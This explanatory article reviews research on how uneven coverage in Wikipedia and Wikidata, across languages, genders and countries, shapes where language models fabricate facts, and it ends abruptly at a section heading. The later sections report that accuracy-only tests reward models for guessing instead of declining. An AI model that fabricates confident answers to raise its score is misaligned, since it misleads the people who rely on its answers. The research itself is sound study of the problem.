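# How gaps in reference sources determine where language models fabricate

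## What do encyclopedias leave out, and how does that reach a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, including Wikipedia, the volunteer-written encyclopedia. The models answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce false answers in the same assured tone. Wikipedia covers some countries, people and languages far more fully than others, and researchers have begun to ask whether models make errors most often on subjects that reference works neglect.

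A hypothetical biology professor at a large American research university has published for thirty years and has no Wikipedia article, which is normal in her profession. According to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026), only 19.42 percent of women and 12.66 percent of men who are full professors in such departments have one. A student asks a chat assistant, with web search switched off, where the professor grew up and who supervised her doctorate. The assistant replies that she comes from Duluth, Minnesota, and names an ecologist at Wisconsin as her supervisor. Both statements are false, and neither appears in any document.

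Such a reply is a *fabrication*, also called a confabulation or hallucination, which is a specific, false statement that a model presents as fact without having learned it. During training, the model reads a passage, predicts the next fragment, compares its prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. After trillions of these adjustments, the weights hold much of what the text said, but not as a list that anyone could look through. Answering from the weights alone, without looking anything up, is called *parametric recall*. The model predicts the same way whether or not the professor's home town appeared in the training text. A sentence about where someone grew up calls for a place name, and some place name is always the most probable.

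A *plain error*, by contrast, comes from source text that was outdated or wrong. Suppose the professor moved from Ohio to Oregon last year and the model still places her in Ohio. It learned this from text that was once correct, and the news of her move came after the *training cutoff*, the date after which nothing was added to the training data. A model can also repeat a source's mistake. Or it may reply that it has no reliable information about her, which is called *abstention*. Many tests record only whether an answer was right, so they score a fabrication, an outdated fact and an abstention the same way. Readers therefore need to know what a study counted to interpret its *hallucination rate*, the share of a model's claims or answers that the study counts as fabricated.

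### From the encyclopedia to the answer

Wikipedia reaches a model's answers most directly as training text. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, a statistical portrait from the Pew Research Center, mention its use in training the language models behind many AI products. Developers have also tended to give it more weight than its share of the data. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it used about 3.4 passes through English Wikipedia but less than half a pass through its far larger crawl of the open web. Most leading developers no longer publish their training mixtures, so outsiders can't say how common such ratios are now. Models tend to recall text that is repeated often in training, which favors a person whose life is summarized in a Wikipedia article, while what a model learns about anyone else depends on which pages the crawl picked up.

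An encyclopedia can also reach a model when it answers a question. Many assistants now use *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents, by web search or from a database, and gives them to the model before it answers. Seets and colleagues note that Wikipedia is one of the most frequent sources in Google's results. Web crawlers, AI bots and other nonhuman visitors accounted for more than 88 billion views of its pages in 2025, but that total includes programs collecting training text as well as programs fetching pages for live questions, so it doesn't show how much of the traffic was retrieval. For the biology professor, retrieval would have to find a laboratory page or an old press release instead of a Wikipedia article.

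Wikipedia also serves as an answer key for tests of language models. People who write these tests need questions whose answers they can check, and an encyclopedia supplies thousands of them with little effort. Some tests are *closed-book*, so the model must answer unaided, while *open-book* tests provide a text that contains the answer. A test of either kind built from Wikipedia articles has no questions about people who lack an article, so its hallucination rate would not include errors like the professor's imaginary supervisor.

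### The size of the gaps

*A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)*, by Redi, Gerlach and colleagues (2020) at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, draws on more than 250 references to classify what Wikipedia and its sister projects lack. It defines a knowledge gap as an inequality in what the projects cover or in how much different groups of people take part, and it sorts the gaps by whether they concern readers, contributors or content. The content gaps it lists include uneven coverage by the subject's gender, sexual orientation and cultural background, by place and wealth, by period (recent events get more space) and by language, as well as uneven treatment of topics that matter to many readers. It also lists missing images, scarce machine-readable data and prose too difficult for many adults.

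For a language model, gaps among contributors matter mainly because they cause gaps in content. A *coverage gap* here means a systematic shortfall in what a reference source includes about a group of subjects, measured against a stated baseline. Much of the difficulty lies in measuring against that baseline.

Coverage differs most between languages. Each *language edition* of Wikipedia is a separate encyclopedia with its own articles and editors. In December 2025 the editions had over 66 million articles in total. The English edition has drawn 49 percent of all page views since 2015 and has 45 percent of active editors (accounts with at least one edit in the past 30 days), according to Seets and colleagues. The sizes of some editions in late 2026 were as follows:

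| Language edition | Articles | Active editors |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,000 | 252,465 |
| German | 3,170,000 | 33,262 |
| Japanese | 1,532,000 | 22,792 |
| Arabic | 1,342,000 | 5,443 |
| Waray | 1,267,000 | 80 |
| Welsh | 285,000 | 178 |
| Hindi | 173,000 | 818 |
| Swahili | 140,000 | 220 |
| Amharic | 16,000 | 71 |
| Zulu | 13,000 | 43 |

Hindi is the third most-spoken language in the world, yet its Wikipedia has fewer articles than the one in Welsh, which has under a million speakers. Amharic has tens of millions of speakers, but its Wikipedia is about 1/460 the size of the English one. It is a typical *low-resource language*, one with little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. An edition can also have less substance than its article count suggests. A program wrote most of the articles in Waray, a regional language of the Philippines, which is not the case for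 Hindi or Swahili. The same program made the edition in Cebuano, another Philippine language, the second largest of all.

The most careful evidence on geography comes from *Poor attention* (Ruprechter, Burghardt and Helic, 2023), a study of Wikipedia articles about events from 2016 to 2020. It covers 17,490 articles in the English, German, Spanish and Italian editions, all about events with a date and a country in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. Of the 7,921 English articles, 67.9 percent concerned events in high-income countries and 2.1 percent events in low-income ones. The United States and the United Kingdom alone accounted for 30.3 percent. High-income countries hold roughly 16 percent of the world's people and low-income countries about 9 percent, so high-income countries have roughly eighteen times as many English event articles per person as low-income ones.

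The paper opens with two terrorist attacks that took place within twelve hours of each other in November 2020, one at Kabul University and one in Vienna. The Kabul attack killed more people, but the English article on the Vienna attack drew considerably more views and edits. By 2022, 35 language editions had an article on the Vienna attack and 26 had an article on the Kabul one.

One pair proves little, so Ruprechter and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict whether an article would get more than ten views in its first week, using features such as the type of event, the country's population and how much attention the language edition's readers normally give that country. They then calculated how much the country's income per head raised or lowered each prediction. Higher income went with a better chance of passing ten views in all four editions, though the correlations were modest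 (0.14 for English and 0.30 for German). Among articles that did pass ten views, however, events in poorer countries had higher predicted views, with a correlation of −0.55 in English.

This is probably a selection effect, because only the gravest events in poor countries get an article that anyone reads in the first week, whereas a rich country's cycling races and mayoral elections routinely get one. The mix of events is consistent with this, since the four editions covered disasters in poorer countries fairly often but rarely covered their politics or culture. A model trained on these articles therefore gets much more text about a poor country's bombings and earthquakes than about its ordinary elections. The study measured attention and coverage on Wikipedia and did not test any language model.

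The gender gap has been tracked the longest. WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write Wikipedia's missing articles about women, counted 432,400 women among the English edition's 2,125,458 biographies in April 2026. That is 20.34 percent, up from 15.53 percent in October 2014. The share in the Czech edition is 18.4 percent, according to Wikimedia Czech Republic's *Women Shape Wikipedia. Join Women’s Month on Wikipedia 2026* (2026). Women made up 28 percent of the biographies added to the English edition in 2025. If that proportion holds, their overall share will approach 28 percent but never exceed it.

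Wikidata, which stores facts as short machine-readable statements (this person's occupation is physicist, that city lies in Peru) on more than 100 million subjects, has much the same imbalances. Search engines and question-answering systems draw on both Wikidata and Wikipedia. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers that measured Wikidata's gaps. Fewer than 22 percent of Wikidata's entries on people are about women. Eleven languages supply half of its content, and most languages have almost none. White people make up 37 percent of the people in the database but 84 percent of its scientists. Western artists typically have four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks nine times as many as non-Western ones. These figures come from separate studies from different years, and the review also includes results that don't fit the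 pattern. For instance, descriptions of men and women in the European Parliament did not differ significantly in how much they said about family.

### Missing, short, or in another language

A single figure for "the gap" combines cases that differ in ways that matter when a model has to answer a question. A subject may have no article, like the professor. It may have a three-sentence article that gives only a birth year and an occupation. Or it may have a long, well-sourced article in Russian and none in English.

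Ripoll and colleagues similarly distinguish between missing and incomplete entries in Wikidata, and add a third category for inaccurate ones. Most subjects in any reference work belong to the *long tail*, the many subjects about which little has been written. A short entry on one of these subjects may be the only place a fact appears in a model's training data. A fact that appears only once is called a *monofact*.

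Gaps in the number of articles can differ from gaps in their length, as in the census of American biology departments behind the professor's statistics. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar listed 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the faculties and checked who had a Wikipedia biography. Women's biographies were longer than those of men with the same research record, according to *Women in blue?*, a review of the results by Bayer and Czarking0 (2026) in *The Signpost*, the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors. A comparison of length alone in this group would show a gap in favour of women, despite the encyclopedia's overall figure of 20 percent.

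English Wikipedia articles often lack facts that other language editions contain, even when both cover the same subject. In an earlier analysis cited in *WikiGap* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), only the Russian edition mentioned a connection between Tim Cook, then head of Apple, and the war in Ukraine. Such facts, and articles that exist only in another language, are easy to overlook because many people assume that English Wikipedia contains everything the other editions do. Wang and colleagues call this the English-as-superset assumption and report that it persists even among researchers who use several editions to train language models. They built a tool that displays missing facts from the French, Russian and Chinese editions beside the English text and tested it with 21 people. Before using it, most of them had not realised that the English articles were missing anything.

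If an encyclopedia covers a fact only in Russian, the model may have been trained on it, and a search tool can still fetch and translate the page. If the article is short, training and search both provide little more than the subject's name. If there is no article in any language, anything the model gets right must come from outside the encyclopedia.

### Compared with what?

Women are 20.34 percent of the people in English Wikipedia. Whether that is a large shortfall depends on what share one would expect. A simple way to express it is a ratio,

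$$R = \frac{\text{share of the group in the source}}{\text{share of the group in the baseline}},$$

where 1 means that the source matches the baseline. Against the world's population, about half of which is female, *R* is 0.41.

Encyclopedias are supposed to cover notable people, and most societies kept women out of the positions that make a person notable, so few people think an encyclopedia should mirror the population. In *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, Koren (2025) tried to estimate what share of women to expect given this exclusion. He counted the women in five lists of essential subjects that Wikipedia's editors maintain. The shares ranged from 5.4 percent, in a list with 203 people, to 16.8 percent in the longest, with 14,645. The share generally rises as the lists become less selective, and it would be about 50 percent in an encyclopedia of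 everyone who ever lived. Interpolating between those points, he estimated roughly 25 percent for an encyclopedia with two million biographies. With that as the expected share, *R* becomes 0.81, and the gap shrinks from thirty percentage points to five.

Koren calls the extrapolation "rather pseudo-scientific". It also relies on lists compiled by Wikipedia's own editors. If those editors overlook notable women, those women will be missing from the baseline too, and the estimate will understate how much the encyclopedia leaves out.

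The result changes even more with the group studied. Among living people born in the 1990s who have an English biography, 24.5 percent are women, according to figures by Andrew Gray that Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red reproduces. Without athletes, the share is 50.5 percent, because athletes make up about 85 percent of that generation's biographies and only a fifth of those athletes are women. The gender gap for this cohort is therefore almost entirely a gap in sport, and a model asked about novelists or politicians in their early thirties draws on a part of Wikipedia with about as many women as men. Among people born in the 1950s, only 24.7 percent are women even without the athletes.

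A stricter baseline compares people with similar achievements. Schellekens, Holstege and Yasseri (2019), in *Female scholars need to achieve more for equal public recognition*, collected 15,049 physicists, economists and philosophers from Google Scholar and looked up whether each had a Wikipedia page. They controlled for the h-index, a measure of research impact: a scholar with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Their model estimates the probability *p* of having a page as

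$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{male} + b_2 \ln h + \text{field},$$

and the coefficient for being male came out at 0.557. That makes a man's odds of having a page about 1.75 times those of a woman in the same field with the same h-index. At an average h-index, women were 19 percent less likely than men to have a page in physics, 37 percent in economics and 50 percent in philosophy.

The biology census shows the opposite for recent years. Until 2018, women on those faculties were significantly less likely than men to have a biography. The difference then reversed, and by 2024 women were 25 percent more likely to have one, though the women with biographies had fewer publications and lower h-indexes than the men with biographies. Bayer and Czarking0 also describe a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, in which women in science and technology were more likely than their male colleagues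 to have a German article, with no difference in other fields.

These studies do not strictly contradict one another. They cover different disciplines, and Schellekens and colleagues took names from a list in order of citations, while the biologists worked from complete departments. But the date probably matters most, because the biology figures changed direction within a single series. A language model with a 2018 training cutoff learned from an encyclopedia that covered women biologists less often than men, while one with a 2025 cutoff did not. Depending on its baseline, a study that finds a model less accurate about women in general may be picking up gaps in sport, in history, or in philosophy departments.

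### Why the gaps exist

The gaps partly reflect who edits Wikipedia. Women are roughly 10 to 15 percent of its editors, by Koren's figures, and people who cannot afford a computer or a good connection rarely edit. Readers and editors also encourage one another. When China blocked the Chinese edition in October 2005, contributions from people outside the block fell by 42.8 percent, according to a study that Redi and colleagues cite. In the biology census, members of Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 biographies of women that appeared after 2015, which is the clearest sign that editors' choices can alter coverage.

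The rules for inclusion also create gaps. A subject merits its own article only if it has had "significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject", and editors can nominate an article for deletion if they think it fails this test of *notability*. In a study of more than 20,000 nominated biographies, the sociologist Francesca Tripodi concluded that editors apply the rule unevenly. Furl's summary of that work, *Ms. Categorized*, gives the disproportionate deletion of women's biographies as one reason the gap persists. The Signpost (2021) objected that Tripodi had not allowed for other differences between the men's and women's articles, several of which could have had a large effect. The objection is serious because a raw comparison cannot show whether editors are harsher on women or whether the nominated articles about women and men differ in quality or subject.

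Editors also need sources to cite, and where newspapers are few, censored or in a language that other editors cannot read, they may find none for a notable person. Encyclopedias have no settled way to include knowledge that people pass on by word of mouth. The German survey suggests that coverage follows publicity. The number of a professor's publications and awards did not predict whether the professor had an article, but press coverage had a small positive effect and professional networking had a larger one.

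Ripoll and colleagues separate gaps that editors create from gaps that they inherit. Editors created the extra detail on Western artists, which reflects neither the number of those artists nor their importance. They inherited the scarcity of women among some countries' members of the European Parliament, and they cannot fix it. In most inherited gaps, the people exist, but journalists and publishers wrote little about them. Those same newspapers, books and websites make up most of the rest of a model's training text, so a subject missing from Wikipedia for lack of sources will usually be scarce there too.

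## How does the amount written about a subject affect recall?

A model trained on Wikipedia and the web should recall less about subjects that both neglect. Researchers first tested this by counting documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took thousands of trivia questions and searched the training text of several open models for documents relevant to each one. If the question was where Dante was born, a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest model whose training text they searched was BLOOM, which has 176 billion *parameters* (the weights that training adjusts). It answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when the text held about ten relevant documents, and over 55 percent when it held ten thousand.

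Two results from Kandpal and colleagues suggest that models do worse on rare facts because they have seen fewer relevant documents, not simply because the questions are harder. People who had a background text to read did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and a model retrained without the relevant documents got worse. Where subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. For example, a footballer may appear in ten thousand match reports, none of which mentions where she went to school. Kandpal and colleagues also found that facts scarce in Wikipedia tended to be scarce in three much larger training collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.90.

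Alex Mallen and colleagues used a measure that is easier to obtain, a subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They turned Wikidata statements into 14,000 questions and tested ten models on them closed-book. GPT-3 answered 35 percent correctly overall but only 19 percent of the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's size, answered about 15 percent of those correctly, so size helped mainly with popular subjects. The exception was questions about a subject's country, which models answered well even for obscure subjects because a name often reveals the country.

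Both studies scored answers only as right or wrong. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, told their models to answer "unsure" when in doubt and counted those replies separately. They ranked subjects by popularity and cut the list into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. Because popularity is so concentrated, more than 99.9 percent of films fell in the tail. The results for two models, in percent of all questions, were as follows:

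| Model | Subjects | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | Head | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | Tail | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 both recalled less about subjects with little written about them, but GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers on these subjects because it declined to answer far more often. Among the questions each model answered, the share answered wrongly rose from 37 to 46 percent for GPT-4 and from 65 to 86 percent for Llama 2. Scarce coverage lowers recall for both models, but the number of fabrications also depends on how often a model declines to answer.

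### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model can fabricate precisely because it has learned to predict well. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule allows anyone to work out, such as where a professor grew up. It also concerns *calibration*, the match between a predictor's probabilities and what actually happens. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 percent of those days. The theorem sets a minimum:

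$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{monofact share} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}$$

The hallucination rate here is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. The monofact share is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training statements. The small terms shrink as the training data grows and as the ratio of false statements to true ones increases.

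The monofact share comes from Good-Turing estimation, an old statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements about professors' home towns, and 200 of them are the only mention of their fact. A statement picked at random from the 1,000 has a 20 percent chance of being one of those 200, in which case the other 999 don't contain its fact. The next statement from the same source is in almost the same position, so it has about a 20 percent chance of stating a fact that the training text never mentioned.

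A calibrated model has to put roughly 20 percent of its probability on statements about professors' home towns that it has never read. It can't tell which of these statements are true, and each professor has one right town and thousands of wrong ones, so nearly all of the 20 percent goes to false statements. A model that only repeated its training text would avoid these errors, but its probabilities would be about 20 points off, so the miscalibration term would cancel the monofact share. The 200 monofacts indicate how many more facts of the same kind are missing, and need not be the facts the model gets wrong.

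The proof assumes that the training text is entirely true, that each document has at most one fact, that nobody prompts the model and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A chat assistant breaks several of these conditions. Developers also train it further after the prediction stage, which Kalai and Vempala note reduces fabrication but makes the model less well calibrated. The bound explains why prediction alone leads to fabrication, but it can't be used to calculate an assistant's actual hallucination rate.

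The last assumption is the least realistic in fields with underlying patterns. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA. The higher the monofact share in the training data, the more often the models produced correct answers they had never seen. The assumption is much closer to the truth for biographical facts, because known chemical formulas contain clues to which unseen ones will work, while the home towns of other professors reveal little about where a particular professor grew up.

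Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on bigram models, which learn only which item tends to follow which. These models were simple enough that they could train thousands of them. They trained each model on 10,000 lines and controlled how often lines repeated. Each line was a true film record listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 percent, almost in a straight line. The share of false records could stay below the monofact share because the models also became less calibrated.

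Part of the rise may come from the crudeness of bigram models, which can join the start of one film's record to the end of another's and have more chances to do so when few lines repeat. But Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of model behind chat assistants, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Those models also fabricated less when fewer biographies appeared only once.

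### A formula for recall

Scholarly references don't fit the monofact account well. Even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's web page and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore saw no statistical reason for models to fabricate references, though models notoriously do, and suggested limited capacity as one possible cause. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's capacity and a topic's frequency together affect recall.

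Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "Education" down to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". They told the models to return only a list, so the models almost never abstained, and any that could not recall ten real papers had to invent some. An automated service, SourceVerify, looked up the 8,913 references in catalogues. Each reference gained points for a correct title, identifier, author list, year and venue, and lost points for details that conflicted with the catalogues. The researchers multiplied this total by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

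To fit a formula they used only the 16 *dense* models, which apply all their parameters to every fragment of text, with 3,661 of the references:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions. *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature, and serves as a proxy for the amount of training text about the topic. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

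Take a model with 70 billion parameters. The logarithm of 70 is 1.85, which contributes 2.73 to the sum. Climate change has about 1.2 million works, which contribute 2.80, and subtracting 5.19 leaves 0.34, for a quality of 0.58. Rural dropout prevention has 32 works, which contribute only 0.69. The sum falls to −1.77 and the quality to 0.15. The same calculation gives these values for other sizes:

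| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural dropout prevention (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1,600 billion | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1,600 billion), measured | 0.90 | 0.43 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, was not among the 16 models behind the formula, and it uses only part of its parameters at a time. The prediction for climate change was nearly exact, and the one for rural dropout prevention was too high. But each measured value is based on about ten references. Across all 24 topics, V4 Pro's quality had almost no correlation with topic frequency (0.02, compared with a typical 0.55 across the 38 models). Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling, since most of its references were correct whatever the topic. The contrast between 0.90 and 0.43 is real for those two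 topics, but it overstates how steadily the model's quality falls as topics become rarer.

Model size alone explains 42 percent of the variation in quality, and topic frequency explains a further 18 percent. The remaining 40 percent comes from other differences, such as how developers chose and cleaned their data. For example, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 both have 8-billion-parameter versions, but one scored 0.32 and the other 0.05. According to the formula, a tenfold increase in parameters raises quality about as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works.

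When Smith and colleagues ignored relevance and counted only whether each title belonged to a real paper, the formula fitted just as well, and the effect of topic frequency was slightly larger. This suggests that low quality on narrow topics isn't only due to a shortage of relevant papers, though a model may struggle to list ten on a subject with 32 works and would lose points for listing real papers on neighbouring subjects.

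### Signal and noise

The formula's shape comes from an idea about how models store facts. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has independent directions to put them in, so it gives them overlapping directions, an arrangement called *superposition*. When the model retrieves one concept, traces of the others come with it. The theory treats the concept's own strength as a signal that grows with its frequency *f* in training, and the traces as noise that shrinks as the number of available directions *N* grows:

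$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{f^{\,b}}{1/\sqrt{N}} = f^{\,b}\sqrt{N}$$

The exponent *b* sets how quickly strength grows with frequency, *f*. The logarithm of the product *f*^*b*√*N* is *b* log *f* + ½ log *N*, which has the same form as the sum in the fitted formula, with *S* standing in for frequency and *P* for the number of directions, *N*. On this account, a larger model can recall rarer facts because it has less noise to overcome. Smith and colleagues chose the S-curve for convenience, and they say their data are consistent with this account but don't rule out others.

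Models at the bottom of the curve recall almost nothing and fill in templates instead. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, only 22 of which could be verified. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references and cited a "Smith" under every topic.

In the middle range, recall improves steadily with both model size and the amount written about a subject. Many errors there are partial, such as giving the wrong year or journal for a real paper. The share of fully verified references was 30 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 63 percent for the 70-billion version and 72 percent for the 405-billion version. The larger versions also recalled less-cited papers. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for the 8-billion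 version and 806 for the 405-billion version.

Among the largest models, recall of common topics has little room left to improve, while recall of rare ones is still improving slowly. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural dropout prevention, about thirty times as many as V4 Pro has. The rounded coefficients in their paper give a figure closer to 33 trillion, which suggests that such extrapolations are very rough.

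All the topics and references were in English, and the relationship could be quite different in a low-resource language. OpenAlex counts measure training text only indirectly. A higher count may mean a topic has more separate facts to learn, rather than more repetitions of each. The 384 data points behind the fit come from only 16 models and 24 topics, so the real uncertainty is wider than the published margins.

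Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, so his four co-authors checked the tool by hand on 288 references. It agreed with them 94.4 percent of the time. In all 17 errors, it failed to confirm a real paper. If it misses obscure papers more often than famous ones, the study somewhat overstates the effect of frequency.

### Tests of newer models

Smith and colleagues only observed existing models, so they could not vary frequency by itself. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a small experiment that did this. The researchers invented 100 people in 50 pairs and continued a model's training on 40 sentences about each person. They changed only how often each member of a pair appeared with a given cue, such as an institution. Changing these frequencies shifted which person in a pair the model later preferred as an answer. At least in this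 artificial setting, frequency can therefore steer a model toward the wrong name when someone else is more strongly linked to the cue.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports a contrary result for models, including GPT-5.2, that had to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. The researchers counted how often each concept occurred in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and found almost no correlation (−0.04) with how often the models hallucinated its code. This may be because a diagnosis can be common in hospitals while its numerical code hardly ever appears in text that models train on. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that mentions of a subject do little to help recall unless the answer appears with them.

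A subject's popularity still affects how well much newer models recall everyday facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on 1,400 short factual questions. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent overall, but the leading models scored only 22 to 28 percent on the hardest of seven tiers of questions. Li assigned questions to tiers partly by which models could answer them, so the tiers are not independent evidence of how obscure the facts are.

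Li's comparisons with outside measures are more informative. Models could identify computer scientists with fewer than 100 citations about 7 percent of the time, against 59 percent for those with 10,000 or more. Models often identified some little-cited people because they were associated with widely used software. They identified researchers with common East Asian surnames only 23 percent of the time, against 45 percent for people with distinctive names and similar citation counts. For facts from Wikidata, English Wikipedia page views correlated strongly with recall (0.77, though on only 78 questions). Once Li took page views into account, the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article did not further help predict recall.

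Fame also improved recall of names much more than recall of founding years. Models recalled the names of obscure institutions and places 30 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for prominent ones. For founding years, recall rose only from 26 to 47 percent. People often mention a famous bridge but seldom say when it opened. Models also gave confident wrong answers for founding years in 37 to 47 percent of cases, compared with under 1 percent for capital cities, since almost any four-digit number looks plausible as a year.

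A model may answer a question wrongly even when the fact is in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first showed each model the article's text up to just before the fact and checked whether it could fill in the rest. They then asked plain questions about the same fact, in different wordings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95 to 98 percent of the facts in context, but without reasoning first they failed to answer the questions reliably for roughly a quarter to a third of them.

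Popularity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the stored facts, it could recall 84.6 percent of those from the popular pages and 63.3 percent of those from the obscure ones. When the model reasoned before answering, this 21-point gap shrank to 12.5 points. Many failures that earlier researchers had blamed on missing knowledge were therefore failures to recall stored facts. The signal-and-noise account could fit these results if a hundred words of the original article give the model a stronger cue than a bare question does, but neither team tested that.

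Li's hardest questions suggest that even the largest models never stored some facts. Calderon and colleagues would not have found many of these, because every fact in their test came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favor in training. Their figure of 95 to 98 percent does not cover people like the biology professor, who has no Wikipedia article.

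## When does a model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance?

Two models can know equally little about a set of subjects and still fabricate at very different rates. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, tested 25 models on subjects sampled from Wikidata. Each request named a subject and asked for an overview of about 200 words with three specific facts, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. Software then checked whether the reply matched the subject's Wikipedia description, failed to match it, or declined to answer. The results for four of the models, in percent of all replies, were as follows (the figures for the two GPT models combine rates that the paper gives separately):

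| Model | Matched | Did not match | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8 | 58.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.1 | 21.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.5 | 3.9 | 49.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, small open models from Meta and Google, matched the description equally often, though not necessarily for the same subjects. When they did not give a matching description, Llama declined to answer about half the time and Gemma about one time in 25. This difference accounts for the whole gap of almost 29 points in their hallucination rates, here meaning the share of replies that did not match. The software that judged matches agreed with human judges only 79 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little, but this gap is large.

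When a reply matched, the software checked the three facts. About 52 percent of these were wrong or missing for each model, so their knowledge of details was also equally poor.

GPT-5 mini rarely described the wrong thing, but it declined half the requests and so produced far fewer correct descriptions than GPT-4.1 mini, which answered nearly everything.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep fabricating after their later training largely because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of a random birthday.

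Suppose two models know the answers to the same 400 questions on a 1,000-question test. The first declines to answer the other 600 and scores 40 percent. The second guesses at all 600, gets 30 right, and scores 43 percent. The second model ranks higher even though it made 570 false statements.

In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

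*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, reports that only one of ten influential tests gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 percent, but its right answers also fell, from 49 to 42 percent. The other three models also gave fewer right answers. A developer who adopted the remedy would therefore see lower scores on any test that counts only right answers, though not on one that deducts enough for wrong ones.

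The argument is convincing about what the tests reward. It is harder to establish from outside how far developers train toward those tests, and the incentive clearly leaves them some choice. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were subject to the same popular tests, and *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers of both had also trained them to decline when they lacked an answer. Their results on KGHaluBench still differed widely.

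Kalai and Vempala's bound applies only to well-calibrated models, and an assistant that declines to answer when unsure need not be well calibrated, so the bound does not make fabrication unavoidable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page that summarizes the research, also says that fabrication is avoidable because a model can abstain.

### Recognizing a name

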